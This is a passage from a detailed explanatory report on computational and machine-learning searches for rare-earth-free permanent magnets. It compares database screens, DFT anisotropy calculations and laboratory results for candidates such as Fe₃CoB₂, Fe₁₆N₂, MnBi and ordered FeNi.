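Sixteen of the 22 ferromagnets contain cobalt. Co₂MnSi is 59% cobalt by weight, so a 3 kg motor magnet made of Co₂MnSi would need almost 1.8 kg of cobalt, costing about $88 at an assumed price of $50 per kilogram. That is close to the $98 estimated earlier for the rare earths in an NdFeB magnet. Cobalt also has supply risks, because the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of it and Chinese companies refine most of it.

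Other candidates are much worse. The same 3 kg of Fe₃RhN would contain about 1.1 kg of rhodium, a precious metal that costs well over $100,000 per kilogram. Mines worldwide produce only a few tens of tonnes of rhodium a year, enough for tens of thousands of such motors, while people bought 17 million electric cars in 2024. Fe₃PdN has a similar but less severe problem with palladium. Seven of the 22 contain germanium or gallium, both of which China put under export licensing in 2023, so a carmaker that switched to one of them to avoid the rare-earth licences would still need export licences.

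The table sets out seven candidates from the 2024 version. Percentages are by weight.

| Compound | Crystal | Evidence on anisotropy | Elements that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂MnSi | Cubic | Measured at 0.008 MJ/m³ | Cobalt, 59% |
| Co₂FeAl | Cubic | Cubic pattern in films | Cobalt, 59% |
| Co₂MnAl | Cubic | Very small | Cobalt, 59% |
| VFeCoGe | Cubic | Its relative CoFeCrGe is soft | Germanium, 30%; cobalt, 25% |
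| Co₂TaAl | Cubic | Probably small, from its symmetry | Tantalum, 56%; cobalt, 36% |
| Fe₃RhN | Cubic | Probably small, from its symmetry | Rhodium, 36% |
| Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ | Hexagonal | Unknown | None |

Only three of the 22 contain neither cobalt nor a precious metal. One of these, AlFe₃C, is cubic. Another, Ba(FeO₂)₂, is an iron oxide. The magnetic moments in most iron oxides at least partly oppose each other, so its magnetization is unlikely to be much higher than ferrite's.

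The third is Li₂Fe₁₂P₇, which looks like the most promising compound in the table. It is three quarters iron by weight, and compounds with this type of formula usually form hexagonal crystals, many of which have a single easy axis. Its predicted Curie temperatures of 643–734 K are above the 550 K threshold, but they are less certain than those for the cobalt compounds because phosphorus-rich materials are scarce in the database. Researchers would need to calculate or measure its anisotropy and magnetization to know whether it is worth making into a magnet.

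### What the screen was designed to find

Itani and colleagues designed the screen to find high ordering temperatures, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing permanent magnets. High ordering temperatures matter for many devices besides motors, including the spin-wave devices that Friedel and colleagues have in mind. The old compounds on the list also provided an accidental test of the models, since the team had meant to screen only materials absent from its database. The boosted trees came within 6 K of the measured ordering temperature for Co₂MnSi and within 31 K for Co₂MnAl. These were fairly easy cases, because the training data very likely included other cobalt Heusler compounds.

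A search for permanent magnets could reuse most of the procedure. The Materials Project gives the crystal structure of every compound it lists, so the team could have removed the cubic ones with one extra condition. Other researchers have already calculated more of the relevant properties for Heusler compounds. The *DXMag Computational HeuslerDB*, from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, covers 27,864 three-element compounds and gives Curie or Néel temperatures for about 1,200 of them. It also has machine-learning estimates of anisotropy for 131,544 four-element compounds, the group to which VFeCoGe belongs.

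Even with better filters, the search would still cover only compounds that the Materials Project already lists. Snyder (2026), in *The Possibility of New Complex Magnet Materials*, points out that Nd₂Fe₁₄B has a complex crystal structure, and that researchers expect there are millions of other complex compounds that nobody has made. He thinks that artificial intelligence, accurate calculations and automated laboratories could now find a material with a magnetization above 2.5 T or a magnet with an energy product above 800 kJ/m³. These targets are very ambitious, because the first exceeds even the 2.4 T of the iron-cobalt in alnico and the second is far above the theoretical limit of about 515 kJ/m³ for Nd₂Fe₁₄B.

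## Calculating the properties the database lacks

A search for permanent magnets needs the anisotropy constant K1, which NEMAD has no field for. Physicists can calculate K1 from a compound's crystal structure using density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for computing a material's properties from quantum mechanics. DFT also gives the magnetization and an estimate of whether the compound is stable enough to make.

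### From a crystal structure to magnetization and stability

Describing a crystal exactly would require calculating the effect of every electron on every other, which is far beyond any computer. DFT instead uses the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. The user enters the positions of the atoms, and the program starts with an estimated density. It calculates how electrons would arrange themselves in the electric field of that density and the atomic nuclei, uses the result as its next estimate, and repeats until the density stops changing. It then calculates the crystal's total energy. One ingredient, the exchange-correlation functional, is always an approximation because nobody knows its exact form.

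For a magnet, the program keeps separate densities for the two spin directions. The difference between them gives the magnetic moment, and dividing by the volume gives the magnetization. For example, Tao, Ridwan and colleagues (2026), in *High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys*, calculated a moment of 74.9 Bohr magnetons for a block of Y₂Co₁₇ with a volume of 720.3 cubic ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). One Bohr magneton per cubic ångström corresponds to 11.65 T, so the magnetization is

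(74.9/720.3) × 11.65 T ≈ 1.21 T.

To judge whether a compound is stable, researchers compare its energy with that of the other materials its atoms could form. Suppose that a compound A₃B has an energy 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom below that of the separate elements, and that another compound, AB, is 0.20 eV per atom below. The four atoms in a unit of A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with an average energy 0.10 eV per atom below the elements. A₃B is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the best alternative. Physicists call this difference its energy above the convex hull. A compound on the hull is stable, at least at absolute zero. One slightly above it may still be possible to make, and many searches accept compounds up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

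These energies are less reliable for some rare-earth compounds. Tao and colleagues note that the Materials Project puts GdCo₂ 1.63 eV per atom above the hull, even though the compound exists. They attribute the error to the treatment of gadolinium's 4f electrons. This problem does not affect a search for magnets without rare earths.

### Why anisotropy is hard to calculate

The anisotropy constant is the difference between two total energies per unit volume, one with the magnetization along the easy axis and the other with it at right angles. For a strong magnet compound, the difference should be at least 1 MJ/m³. An atom in an iron-rich crystal occupies about 12 cubic ångströms, so this amounts to

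10⁶ J/m³ × 12 × 10⁻³⁰ m³ = 1.2 × 10⁻²³ J ≈ 0.000075 eV per atom.

That is more than a thousand times smaller than the 0.1 eV allowed in a stability test. The total energy of an iron atom, counting all its electrons, is about 35,000 eV, so the two energies differ by about one part in 500 million. Most programs treat only the outer electrons explicitly, which makes the total smaller, but the difference is still a tiny fraction of it.

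Anisotropy is hard to calculate partly because the program cannot add up the energies of all the electron waves in a crystal. Instead, it uses a grid of sample waves, called k-points, and a coarse grid can produce an error larger than the anisotropy. A very fine grid reduces the error but takes a lot of computing time. The calculation must also include spin-orbit coupling, since without it the energy would be the same for every direction of the magnetization.

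Jami and colleagues avoided the subtraction by calculating the torque on the magnetization instead. If the energy is K1 sin²θ, where θ is the angle from the easy axis, its rate of change with angle is

dE/dθ = K1 sin 2θ.

At 45°, sin 2θ is 1, so the size of the torque equals the anisotropy constant K1. One calculation at that angle therefore gives K1.

### The New Hampshire team's objections

Itani and colleagues built NEMAD from experimental data partly because they distrust density functional theory (DFT) for magnets. They argue that the standard functionals describe strongly interacting electrons poorly, especially in metals like iron, where the electrons that carry the magnetism move through the crystal. They add that the usual way of calculating Curie temperatures works well for only a few materials, that DFT requires a known crystal structure, and that calculations for large unit cells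 (the repeating blocks of a crystal) take too much computing time.

The functionals predict the magnetization of iron fairly well. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* reports a calculated moment of 2.168 Bohr magnetons per iron atom, equivalent to 2.23 T, compared with a measured 2.15 T at room temperature. Calculated Curie temperatures are less reliable, and those for cobalt Heusler compounds were hundreds of degrees too high. A measured Curie temperature from NEMAD is usually the better choice.

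DFT needs a crystal structure, but so would any reliable estimate of anisotropy, because anisotropy depends on how the atoms are arranged. The limit on unit cell size matters more. Jami and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both considered only cells of up to 20 atoms. Nd₂Fe₁₄B, the compound researchers want to replace, has 68 atoms in its unit cell, so neither search could have found it.

The best reply to Itani and colleagues is that DFT can supply the anisotropy constant K1, which papers seldom report. Measuring anisotropy properly requires a single crystal or a well-aligned sample, while measuring a Curie temperature requires only a little powder. A calculated K1 may have a sizable error, and it normally applies at absolute zero rather than at the 450 K of a hot motor, but it is accurate enough to distinguish a compound with 1 MJ/m³ from one with 0.01 MJ/m³.

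### Screening the Materials Project for anisotropy

Jami and colleagues searched the same public database as the New Hampshire team, but they were looking specifically for permanent magnets. They started with about 20,000 calculations on compounds of two elements and applied the cheap filters first:

| Requirement | Compounds left |
|---|---|
| At least one 3d metal, no lanthanides | 8,372 |
| Hexagonal or tetragonal crystal | 2,496 |
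| Magnetization above 0.5 T, at most 20 atoms in the unit cell | 560 |
| Lower energy than the separate elements | 336 |
| At most 0.05 eV per atom above the hull | 200 |
| Contains iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese or chromium | 72 |
| Not an oxide, no platinum or gold | 56 |
| Promising calculated anisotropy and Curie temperature | 10 |
| No earlier report found | 2 |

The second filter would have removed Co₂MnSi and the other cubic Heusler compounds on the New Hampshire list. Only 56 compounds needed the computationally intensive anisotropy calculation.

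The two new compounds are ZnFe and Fe₈N. Their calculated anisotropy constants, 0.75 and 0.57 MJ/m³, are below the team's 1 MJ/m³ threshold for a strong magnet, so the team proposes them as gap magnets. The calculated Curie temperatures of 1230 K and 1585 K look too high. The team used the mean-field approximation, which tends to overestimate them, and the second is above even cobalt's 1360 K. Fe₈N has the same proportions of iron and nitrogen as Fe₁₆N₂, a nitride researchers have studied for decades. Its calculated magnetization of 1.21 T is about half the value usually reported for Fe₁₆N₂, so if the calculation is right, the atoms must be arranged differently. ZnFe would be hard to make by melting the metals together, because zinc boils at 907 °C, far below iron's melting point.

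Other groups have run similar searches and reached quite different shortlists. According to Jami and colleagues, Vishina and co-workers found Fe₂C, Mn₂MoB₄ and Mn₂WB₄ in one search, and Ta₃ZnFe₈, AlFe₂, Co₃Ni₂ and Fe₃Ge in another that covered more than a million database entries. Zhou and colleagues picked Fe₂Ge, Fe₂Sc, Mn₅PB₂, FeB₄ and FeB₂ from a database of measured crystals. (Scandium counts as a rare earth, so Fe₂Sc doesn't really belong on the list.) The three lists have no compound in common, which suggests that a place on any one list depends heavily on the choice of filters. The calculations don't necessarily contradict each other, because the groups started with different elements and used different filters.

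### Novomag

All these searches were limited to compounds already in a database. Physicists at the University of Texas at Austin, Iowa State University and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln also looked for crystals that nobody had described and collected the results in a database called Novomag. The October 2025 release, *Novomag magnetic materials database* (2025), has 3,826 entries, including more than 300 rare-earth-free iron-based magnets that the team found with a genetic algorithm.

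The algorithm starts with random crystal structures for a chosen composition and calculates their energies. It discards the highest-energy structures, combines pieces of the others into new structures, and repeats the process for many generations. To save time, the team's version estimates most of the energies with a simple model of the forces between atoms and keeps adjusting that model to match new DFT results.

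The team concentrated on iron and cobalt, which together have a very high magnetization but usually form cubic crystals with almost no anisotropy. A light third element such as boron, carbon or phosphorus can distort the crystal and give it an easy axis. Chelikowsky and colleagues describe the search as follows:

1. They trained a neural network on known materials to predict the formation energy and magnetization of any structure made of iron, cobalt and a chosen third element.
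2. The network screened between 100,000 and a million hypothetical structures for each choice of third element, leaving a few hundred.
3. The team checked these with DFT and used the genetic algorithm to look for structures with still lower energies at the same compositions. It then retrained the network on the new results.
4. It kept structures no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull and recommended those with both high magnetization and high anisotropy.

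The search produced more than 100 new compounds, about ten of them on the hull. The two best were the borides Fe₃CoB₂ and FeCoB. The team says experiments have since confirmed Fe₃CoB₂, which is tetragonal, but FeCoB is still a prediction. The table compares both with the compounds found by Jami and colleagues and with Nd₂Fe₁₄B. The hardness parameter κ of the two borides and all the energy products are calculated from the formulas given earlier.

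| Compound | Magnetization (T) | Anisotropy constant (MJ/m³) | κ | Upper bound on energy product (kJ/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fe₃CoB₂ | 1.39 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 384 |
| FeCoB | 1.34 | just over 1.0 | 0.84 | 357 |
| ZnFe | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 263 |
| Fe₈N | 1.21 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 291 |
| Nd₂Fe₁₄B | 1.61 | 4.9 | 1.54 | 516 |

Fe₃CoB₂ has 86% of the magnetization of Nd₂Fe₁₄B but only a quarter of its anisotropy, although Chelikowsky and colleagues write that their best candidates rival NdFeB magnets. None of the four candidates reaches a κ of 1, for which Fe₃CoB₂ would need an anisotropy constant of 1.54 MJ/m³. Because Fe₃CoB₂ is semi-hard, the upper bound of 384 kJ/m³ on its energy product would be very difficult to approach. Even so, a magnet with half that energy product would be more than four times as strong as the best ferrite magnets.

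Novomag and NEMAD have almost opposite strengths. The table uses the published field list from NEMAD's 2024 version.

| | NEMAD | Novomag |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 67,573 | 3,826 |
| Source of the values | Experiments reported in papers | DFT calculations |
| Crystal structure | Type, lattice and space group, where the paper gives them | Calculated crystal structure |
| Stability | No field | Formation energy and distance from the hull |
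| Magnetization | Measured, without the field or temperature | Calculated for a perfect crystal |
| Anisotropy | No field | Energy differences between crystal axes |
| Curie temperature | Measured | Not mentioned in the dataset's description |
| Coercivity | Measured, without grain size or heat treatment | Not mentioned in the dataset's description |

Novomag lists up to three anisotropy constants for each compound because some crystals, including FeCoB, have three different axes. The magnetization in such a crystal can reverse by turning through either of two directions, so the lower of the two energy barriers determines how strongly the crystal resists reversal.

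An obvious next step is to take the rare-earth-free ferromagnets in NEMAD with high measured Curie temperatures, remove the cubic ones, and calculate the anisotropy of the rest. The Buffalo group has already matched thousands of NEMAD entries to files of atomic positions, which these calculations need. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have combined NEMAD with calculated anisotropy in a published search for permanent magnets. Even Tao and colleagues, who were looking for permanent magnets, mention NEMAD only as background.

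### A search for soft magnets

The closest study, *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (Avik Mahata and David Priefer, October 2026), combined NEMAD with DFT, but to find soft magnets rather than permanent ones. The alloys were meant for motor cores and transformers, where low coercivity reduces the energy lost each time the field reverses. Mahata and Priefer trained models on the 1,736 NEMAD records that had both a Curie temperature and a coercivity.

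They also tested how much near-duplicate records make such models seem more accurate than they are. When they split the records at random, 172 of the 348 test records had a composition that was also in the training data, and the average error in Curie temperature was 83 K. When they kept all records of the same composition on one side of the split, the error rose to 114 K. A stricter test would also keep all records from the same paper together, but the working file did not list which paper each value came from.

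Coercivity was harder to predict. The average error corresponded to a factor of about four, so if the model predicted 100 Oe, the measured value might be 25 or 400 Oe. Much of this error probably comes from differences between records of the same composition, which no model that uses only the formula can account for. Among the 164 compositions with more than one record, the highest coercivity was typically about four times the lowest.

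Mahata and Priefer then generated 20,000 alloys of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and silicon. Only 11 had a predicted Curie temperature above 1000 K and a coercivity below 100 Oe, and none met both limits once the uncertainty of the predictions was included. When the temperature limit was lowered to 600 K, 127 did. The top-ranked alloy is 47% iron, 24% cobalt and 19% nickel, with a predicted Curie temperature of 940 K and a coercivity of 6 Oe, or about 0.5 kA/m. The coercivity of a typical NdFeB magnet is at least 2,000 times as high. The study used DFT to calculate the energies and magnetic moments of related iron-cobalt structures, but not their anisotropy, and nobody has tested the alloys in a laboratory.

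Reversing the ranking to look for the highest predicted coercivity would probably fail for magnets without rare earths. The amounts of samarium and neodymium were among the strongest influences on the model's coercivity predictions, along with phosphorus and boron. Mahata and Priefer think the model partly recognizes chemical families, such as rare-earth magnets, instead of learning how magnetization reverses. Without samarium or neodymium in the formula, the model would have little basis for predicting a high coercivity.

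### Searches that use generative and reasoning AI

Newer searches use AI to propose the crystals themselves. Tao and colleagues used MatterGen, a model trained on known stable materials. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts it step by step until it resembles a plausible crystal. They generated about 240,000 structures for 3,138 compositions, estimated their energies with a machine-learning model that is faster than DFT, and then checked the 7,162 most promising ones with DFT. This left 344 candidates, five of them on the hull. SmFe₁₂ had the highest magnetization, 1.84 T.

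All the compositions contained samarium or yttrium, so the results don't help in the search for rare-earth-free magnets. The team also treated samarium's 4f electrons as fixed, which left out their contribution to the anisotropy. The fast energy model's total energies had a correlation above 0.999 with DFT, but its distances from the hull had a correlation of only 0.40–0.65. The distance is a small difference between large energies, so small errors in those energies can cause a large relative error in the distance. Anisotropy is a much smaller difference, so it is even more sensitive to such errors.

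*Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* (2026) compared MatterGen with MatEvolve, an AI system that builds new crystals by swapping or adding structural pieces of known ones. When the researchers asked MatterGen for high magnetization, nearly all its best candidates were free of rare earths, but were rich in iron and cobalt and resembled well-known soft magnets. All of MatEvolve's reasonably stable candidates above 1 T contained rare earths, mostly in proportions similar to those in existing permanent magnets. These candidates belonged to families the researchers had supplied as starting examples, so the researchers present them as a check that the system produces sensible crystals, not as discoveries.

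Ames National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Iowa, promotes a broader approach that combines physics models, large numbers of simulations and AI that can reason about the results. An Ames Lab news release, which AZoM also published on 5 June as *Securing America’s Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI* (2026), describes an article by the physicist Prashant Singh. The models use a material's atomic structure and the behaviour of its electrons to estimate its magnetization, resistance to demagnetization and performance when hot. AI tools then use these estimates, along with the cost and availability of the elements, to choose which materials to make.

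Singh argues that a model trained only on data can predict only within the range of that data, while one that includes the physics can predict beyond it. Consistent with this, NEMAD's models make larger errors on compounds from outside the database. But resistance to demagnetization also depends on the grains of the finished magnet, and the release doesn't explain how the method would predict those.

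The release calls the article a roadmap and reports no new magnet compound, so the public result so far is a plan for finding magnets. The release also omits the article's title and journal. The only existing tool it names is DuctGPT, which lets researchers explore possible materials interactively. Singh and his colleagues developed DuctGPT for heat-resistant metal alloys that can bend without breaking, and Ames Lab's *DuctGPT demonstrates how AI can accelerate discovery of next-generation fusion materials* presents it as a tool for fusion research.

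MAGNUMS, a separate project at Iowa State and Ames, includes laboratory work from the start. Ames Lab's *AI-powered hunt for stronger magnets* announced a $2.7 million government grant for the project, in which machine-learning models will screen compounds and chemists will make and test the best ones. The goal is a magnet stronger than today's best neodymium-iron magnets.

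## Predicted magnets that were made and measured

At least three research groups have made magnetic compounds chosen using a database or model. Their predictions of Curie temperature were mostly accurate, but none of the groups has reported a permanent magnet. The leading rare-earth-free candidates (iron nitride, manganese-bismuth and ordered iron-nickel) came from older laboratory work, and the difficulty with them is instead turning anisotropy into coercivity.

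### The Heusler search

Sanvito, Oses and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated discovery of new magnets in the Heusler alloy family*, searched the family that dominates the New Hampshire team's 2024 list. They left out rare earths on purpose. *Machine learning, phase stability, and disorder with the Automatic Flow Framework* (2018) describes the steps:

1. The team used DFT to calculate 236,115 structures, each made from three elements.
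2. They found 35,602 compounds with a lower energy than the separate elements. Of these, 6,778 had a magnetic moment.
3. A full stability test of every compound would have taken about 15 million calculations, so they tested only the 36,540 structures made entirely of transition metals. Just 248 passed.
4. Of the 248, 22 were magnetic. Two of those lost their magnetism when the team let the cubic crystal stretch along one axis, which left 20.
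5. They tried to make four compounds and succeeded with two, Co₂MnTi and Mn₂PtPd.

The team made the samples by melting the metals together in an electric arc under argon. Two of the compounds, Mn₂PtCo and Mn₂PtV, broke up into simpler ones.

The predicted Curie temperature of Co₂MnTi was 940 K and the measured one was 938 K. The close agreement is partly luck, because the prediction method had a typical error of 50 K and the team extrapolated the measured value from a magnetization curve. The simple rule for cobalt Heusler compounds is nearly as accurate, giving 928 K, the same as for Co₂MnSi, which has the same number of valence electrons. Predicting that the compound would form at all was harder, and the team needed the stability calculations to do it.

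Co₂MnTi has a measured moment of 4.29 Bohr magnetons per formula unit at 4 K. Each formula unit occupies 51.1 cubic ångströms, so the magnetization is

(4.29/51.1) × 11.65 T ≈ 0.98 T,

and the upper bound on the energy product is about 190 kJ/m³. That would suit a gap magnet, but the crystal is cubic, so its anisotropy is probably as small as that of Co₂MnSi. Mn₂PtPd has a more suitable tetragonal crystal, but it is an antiferromagnet and contains two precious metals.

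One of the failed samples, the decomposed Mn₂PtV, had a coercivity of 3 T at room temperature after the team subtracted the contribution of one of the by-products. That is within the range of commercial NdFeB magnets. The sample would rank near the top on coercivity alone, but its magnetization was only 0.002 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, far too small to be useful.

Science Foundation Ireland's announcement, *AMBER Researchers Identify 22 New Magnets and New Discovery Procedure* (2017), counted all 22 predicted compounds as new magnets, although the team had made only two. Stefano Curtarolo, who led the work at Duke University, was more careful, telling R&D World that the compounds had taken years to make and that "it doesn't really matter if either of these new magnets proves useful". He saw the ability to predict them quickly as the achievement.

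### Cobalt compounds and cerium alloys

The search at the University of California, Davis, started from measurements, as NEMAD did, and covered more than 13,000 cobalt-rich compounds. Neither of the new ferromagnets named in the CMI summary would suit a motor. TaCo₂Ga has a Curie temperature of 300 K, which is far too low. La₆Co₁₃Bi has a Curie temperature of 550 K, just at the threshold for a strong magnet compound, but 46% of its weight is lanthanum, a rare earth.

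The Davis team also looked for anisotropy, which most of the other searches ignored. According to UC Davis' *A new method to accelerate material discovery*, the method identified several materials that were ferromagnetic at room temperature or had a single easy axis. One of these, Co₂Mg, was a known ferromagnet, but nobody had determined its anisotropy. The team made it and found an easy axis at room temperature, which is necessary but not sufficient for a permanent magnet. Ames National Laboratory's *Database-driven method for discovering new ferromagnets* lists substitute materials for permanent magnets as the project's goal, not as a result.

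Singh, Del Rose and colleagues at Ames National Laboratory trained a model on measured Curie temperatures, as described in *Physics-informed machine learning prediction of Curie temperature of rare-earth magnetic materials*. To test it, they chose two alloys of zirconium, cerium and iron (general formula (Zr,Ce)Fe₂). The laboratory's *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements* reports that the team made the alloys and that the model had successfully predicted their Curie temperatures. The model's average error is about 59 K, according to *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* (2025).

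The Ames alloys also contain a rare earth, cerium, but it is cheap and plentiful, so it doesn't count as a critical element. Both ZrFe₂ and CeFe₂ have cubic crystal structures, so mixtures of them are unlikely to make hard magnets. The laboratory calls the work "an important first step".

| Search | Screened | Tried | Made | Permanent magnet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heusler compounds | 236,115 structures | 4 | 2 | No: one is cubic, the other an antiferromagnet |
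| Davis cobalt compounds | More than 13,000 | Not stated | At least 3 | None reported |
| Ames cerium-zirconium-iron | Not stated | 2 | 2 | No: a test of Curie temperature only |

### Checks against older measurements

Researchers can sometimes test a prediction without making the compound, because somebody has already measured it. In *An accelerating approach of designing ferromagnetic materials via machine learning modeling*, Long, Fortunato and colleagues (2019) predicted which compounds in the Materials Project would have Curie temperatures above 1100 K, then looked up the published values. The largest difference between a predicted and a published value was about 130 K. This was a fairly easy test, because nearly all the compounds they could check were combinations of cobalt and rare earths with similar formulas.

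The models predicted Curie temperatures above 500 K for Co₂TaAl and Co₂NbAl, both on the 2024 New Hampshire list, but *Machine learning, phase stability, and disorder with the Automatic Flow Framework* lists measured values of 260 K and 383 K, respectively.

Older measurements also conflict with some of the DFT results. Jami and colleagues calculated a hardness parameter κ above 1 for four of their shortlisted compounds: CrSb, Fe₂P, FeGe and FeSn. Measurements show that CrSb, FeSn and hexagonal FeGe are antiferromagnets. Fe₂P is a ferromagnet, but its measured Curie temperature is about 217 K, not the calculated 787 K. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing α''-Fe₁₆N₂ as permanent magnet via alloying*, note that adding cobalt and silicon to Fe₂P raises its Curie temperature above 500 K, with a projected energy product of 200 kJ/m³. Researchers could have found the problem with all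 four compounds by checking a database of measured ordering temperatures like NEMAD before calculating their anisotropy.

### MagNex

MagNex is the best-known magnet that a company credits to AI. Materials Nexus (MatNex), a British firm, designed it with a program that combines physics calculations and machine learning. The University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* reports that the firm developed the magnet in three months and that the program has screened well over 100 million compositions.

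The firm and the university then spent a year on DREAM, a government-funded project. Every three months, the program produced a shortlist of alloys. The Sheffield team made them, measured their structure and magnetic properties, and sent back the results to improve the next round of predictions. In the project's last three months, the partners 3D-printed a small demonstration piece from the leading candidate.

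The university's account gives no composition, magnetization, coercivity or energy product for MagNex or the DREAM alloys, and nobody appears to have published independent measurements of them. The team probably has some of these figures, since its equipment includes a SQUID, a sensitive magnetometer that can record a hysteresis loop. Without published figures, nobody outside the project can tell whether MagNex performs more like ferrite or NdFeB.

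The project showed that a team can make and measure alloys quickly enough to correct a model several times a year. The university says this can shorten materials development from about five years to about one. That estimate covers the search for a promising alloy but not factory production of a magnet.

### Iron nitride, manganese-bismuth and iron-nickel

None of the three leading rare-earth-free compounds came from a database search. K. H. Jack found iron nitride, Fe₁₆N₂, in iron-nitrogen alloys that he had gently heated, and described its crystal structure in 1951. Physicists knew by the 1940s that manganese-bismuth, MnBi, was strongly anisotropic, and the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory made magnets from it in 1952. Ordered iron-nickel, FeNi, occurs naturally in meteorites, and a group in Grenoble first made it in the early 1960s by bombarding an ordinary iron-nickel alloy with neutrons in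 a magnetic field.

The table compares Fe₁₆N₂, FeNi and MnBi with Nd₂Fe₁₄B. The magnetization and anisotropy values for Fe₁₆N₂ come from Zhao and colleagues, and Jami and colleagues calculated those for FeNi. The figures for MnBi and the measured coercivities of all three are rounded values from older laboratory work.

| | Nd₂Fe₁₄B | Fe₁₆N₂ | MnBi | Ordered FeNi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetization (T) | 1.61 | 2.3 | about 0.73 | 1.85 |
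| Anisotropy constant K1 (MJ/m³) | 4.3–4.9 | 1.0 | about 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Anisotropy field (T) | 6.7–7.6 | 1.1 | about 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Hardness parameter κ | 1.44–1.54 | 0.49 | about 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Upper bound on energy product (kJ/m³) | 516 | 1,050 | about 106 | 681 |
| Good measured coercivity (T) | up to 4 | about 0.2 | about 0.6 | about 0.2 |
| Good measured energy product (kJ/m³) | 240–360 | about 160, in a thin foil | about 70 | No reliable figure for a solid block |

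Fe₁₆N₂ contains only iron and nitrogen and has the highest magnetization of the four. Its nitrogen atoms stretch the cubic crystal of iron along one direction, which gives it an easy axis. It starts to break down into iron and another nitride, Fe₄N, at roughly 200–250 °C, so manufacturers cannot sinter it. A magnet in a motor at 177 °C would also have little margin before it began to break down.

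The energy product of 160 kJ/m³ comes from a foil about half a micrometre thick, which Jian-Ping Wang's group at the University of Minnesota described in 2016. Wang is also a co-author of *Van Hove Singularity and Phase Instability* (2026), which discloses that he holds equity in Niron Magnetics, the company commercializing the compound, and sits on its board. Independent measurements on solid blocks would be more convincing, although these interests don't make the results wrong.

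MnBi is the only one of the three with a κ above 1. Unusually, its anisotropy rises with temperature, at least up to the operating temperature of a motor. *Transition-Metal-Induced Uniaxial Anisotropy in YFe₃* (2026) cites a fully dense MnBi magnet from 2013 with high coercivity at elevated temperatures. MnBi's low magnetization limits its energy product to about a fifth of the bound for Nd₂Fe₁₄B. That limit is still three times what the best ferrite magnets achieve. MnBi is also 79% bismuth by weight, and China put some bismuth products under export control in February 2025.

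In ordered FeNi, iron and nickel atoms occupy alternating layers, which produces the anisotropy. Both metals are widely available, but their atoms are hard to arrange this way because the layers are stable only below about 320 °C, where the atoms hardly move. In meteorites, the layers formed as the metal cooled through this range over millions of years. In 2017 a Japanese group made them faster by inserting nitrogen, which sorted the atoms into layers, and then removing it. The resulting powder had a coercivity of about 0.18 T.

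### Why coercivity falls short of the anisotropy limit

Physicists often describe the coercivity Hc of a real magnet with the formula

Hc = αHa − NMs.

Ha is the anisotropy field, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that remains after allowing for defects and misaligned grains. The second term is the magnet's own opposing field, where N depends on the shape and packing of the grains.

The simulation by Fischbacher and colleagues described earlier provides realistic values. Imperfect grains reduced the limit of 6.7 T to about 3.2 T, so α was about 0.47. The opposing field of 0.3 T makes N about 0.19. In tesla, the calculation for Nd₂Fe₁₄B is

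0.47 × 6.7 − 0.19 × 1.61 ≈ 2.8 T,

before the small loss to thermal agitation. If Fe₁₆N₂ had equally good grains, its coercivity would be

0.47 × 1.09 − 0.19 × 2.3 ≈ 0.08 T.

Imperfect grains reduce the limit by the same share in both compounds. The opposing field then removes a tenth of what is left for Nd₂Fe₁₄B and more than four fifths for Fe₁₆N₂. Zhao and colleagues call the nitride's high magnetization a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Long grains that lie along the easy axis have a smaller N. An N of 0.1 raises the result for Fe₁₆N₂ to 0.28 T, so grain shape matters far more for this compound than for Nd₂Fe₁₄B.

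Low coercivity also limits the energy product, because the usual bound requires a coercivity of at least Ms/2. For Fe₁₆N₂ that would be 1.15 T, slightly more than its anisotropy field, so even a perfect magnet could not quite reach 1,050 kJ/m³. Below Ms/2, the bound becomes

(BH)max ≤ μ0Hc(Ms − Hc).

A coercivity of 0.22 T would in principle be enough for 360 kJ/m³, the top of the commercial NdFeB range. This assumes a solid block with perfectly aligned grains that keeps its full magnetization until it reverses. At its point of maximum energy product, such a magnet would be on the verge of reversing, and any extra opposing field from a motor's coils would demagnetize it.

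Zhao and colleagues used DFT to test whether adding another metal would improve the magnet, replacing one of the 16 iron atoms with each of 27 metals in turn. They found that 20 of the metals could plausibly enter the crystal. All 27 lowered the magnetization, but eight maintained or raised the anisotropy. The team recommends cobalt, molybdenum and tungsten for laboratory tests.

| Added element | Calculated anisotropy constant (MJ/m³) |
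|---|---|
| None | about 1.7–1.9 |
| Cobalt | 1.92 |
| Molybdenum | 1.93 |
| Tungsten | 2.42 |

The calculated value for the pure compound is well above the measured 1.0 MJ/m³, so the other calculated values are probably too high too. Cobalt and molybdenum make little difference, but tungsten raises the calculated value by about a third. If it raised the real anisotropy constant from 1.0 to 1.35 MJ/m³ and lowered the magnetization to 2.1 T, the formula would give a coercivity of 0.36 T instead of 0.08 T, with the original N of 0.19. But tungsten would make up about 18% of the magnet's weight, and China placed export controls on some tungsten products at the same time as on bismuth.

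### From compound to product

NdFeB magnets reached the market quickly. Masato Sagawa at Sumitomo Special Metals in Japan and John Croat at General Motors developed them independently, and both companies announced them in 1983. Sumitomo was producing sintered magnets by about 1985. For Fe₁₆N₂, more than 70 years passed between Jack's description of the crystal and the first attempts at factory production.

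| | NdFeB | Fe₁₆N₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First description | 1983 | 1951 |
| First production | About 1985 | 2020s |
| Time between them | About 2 years | More than 70 years |

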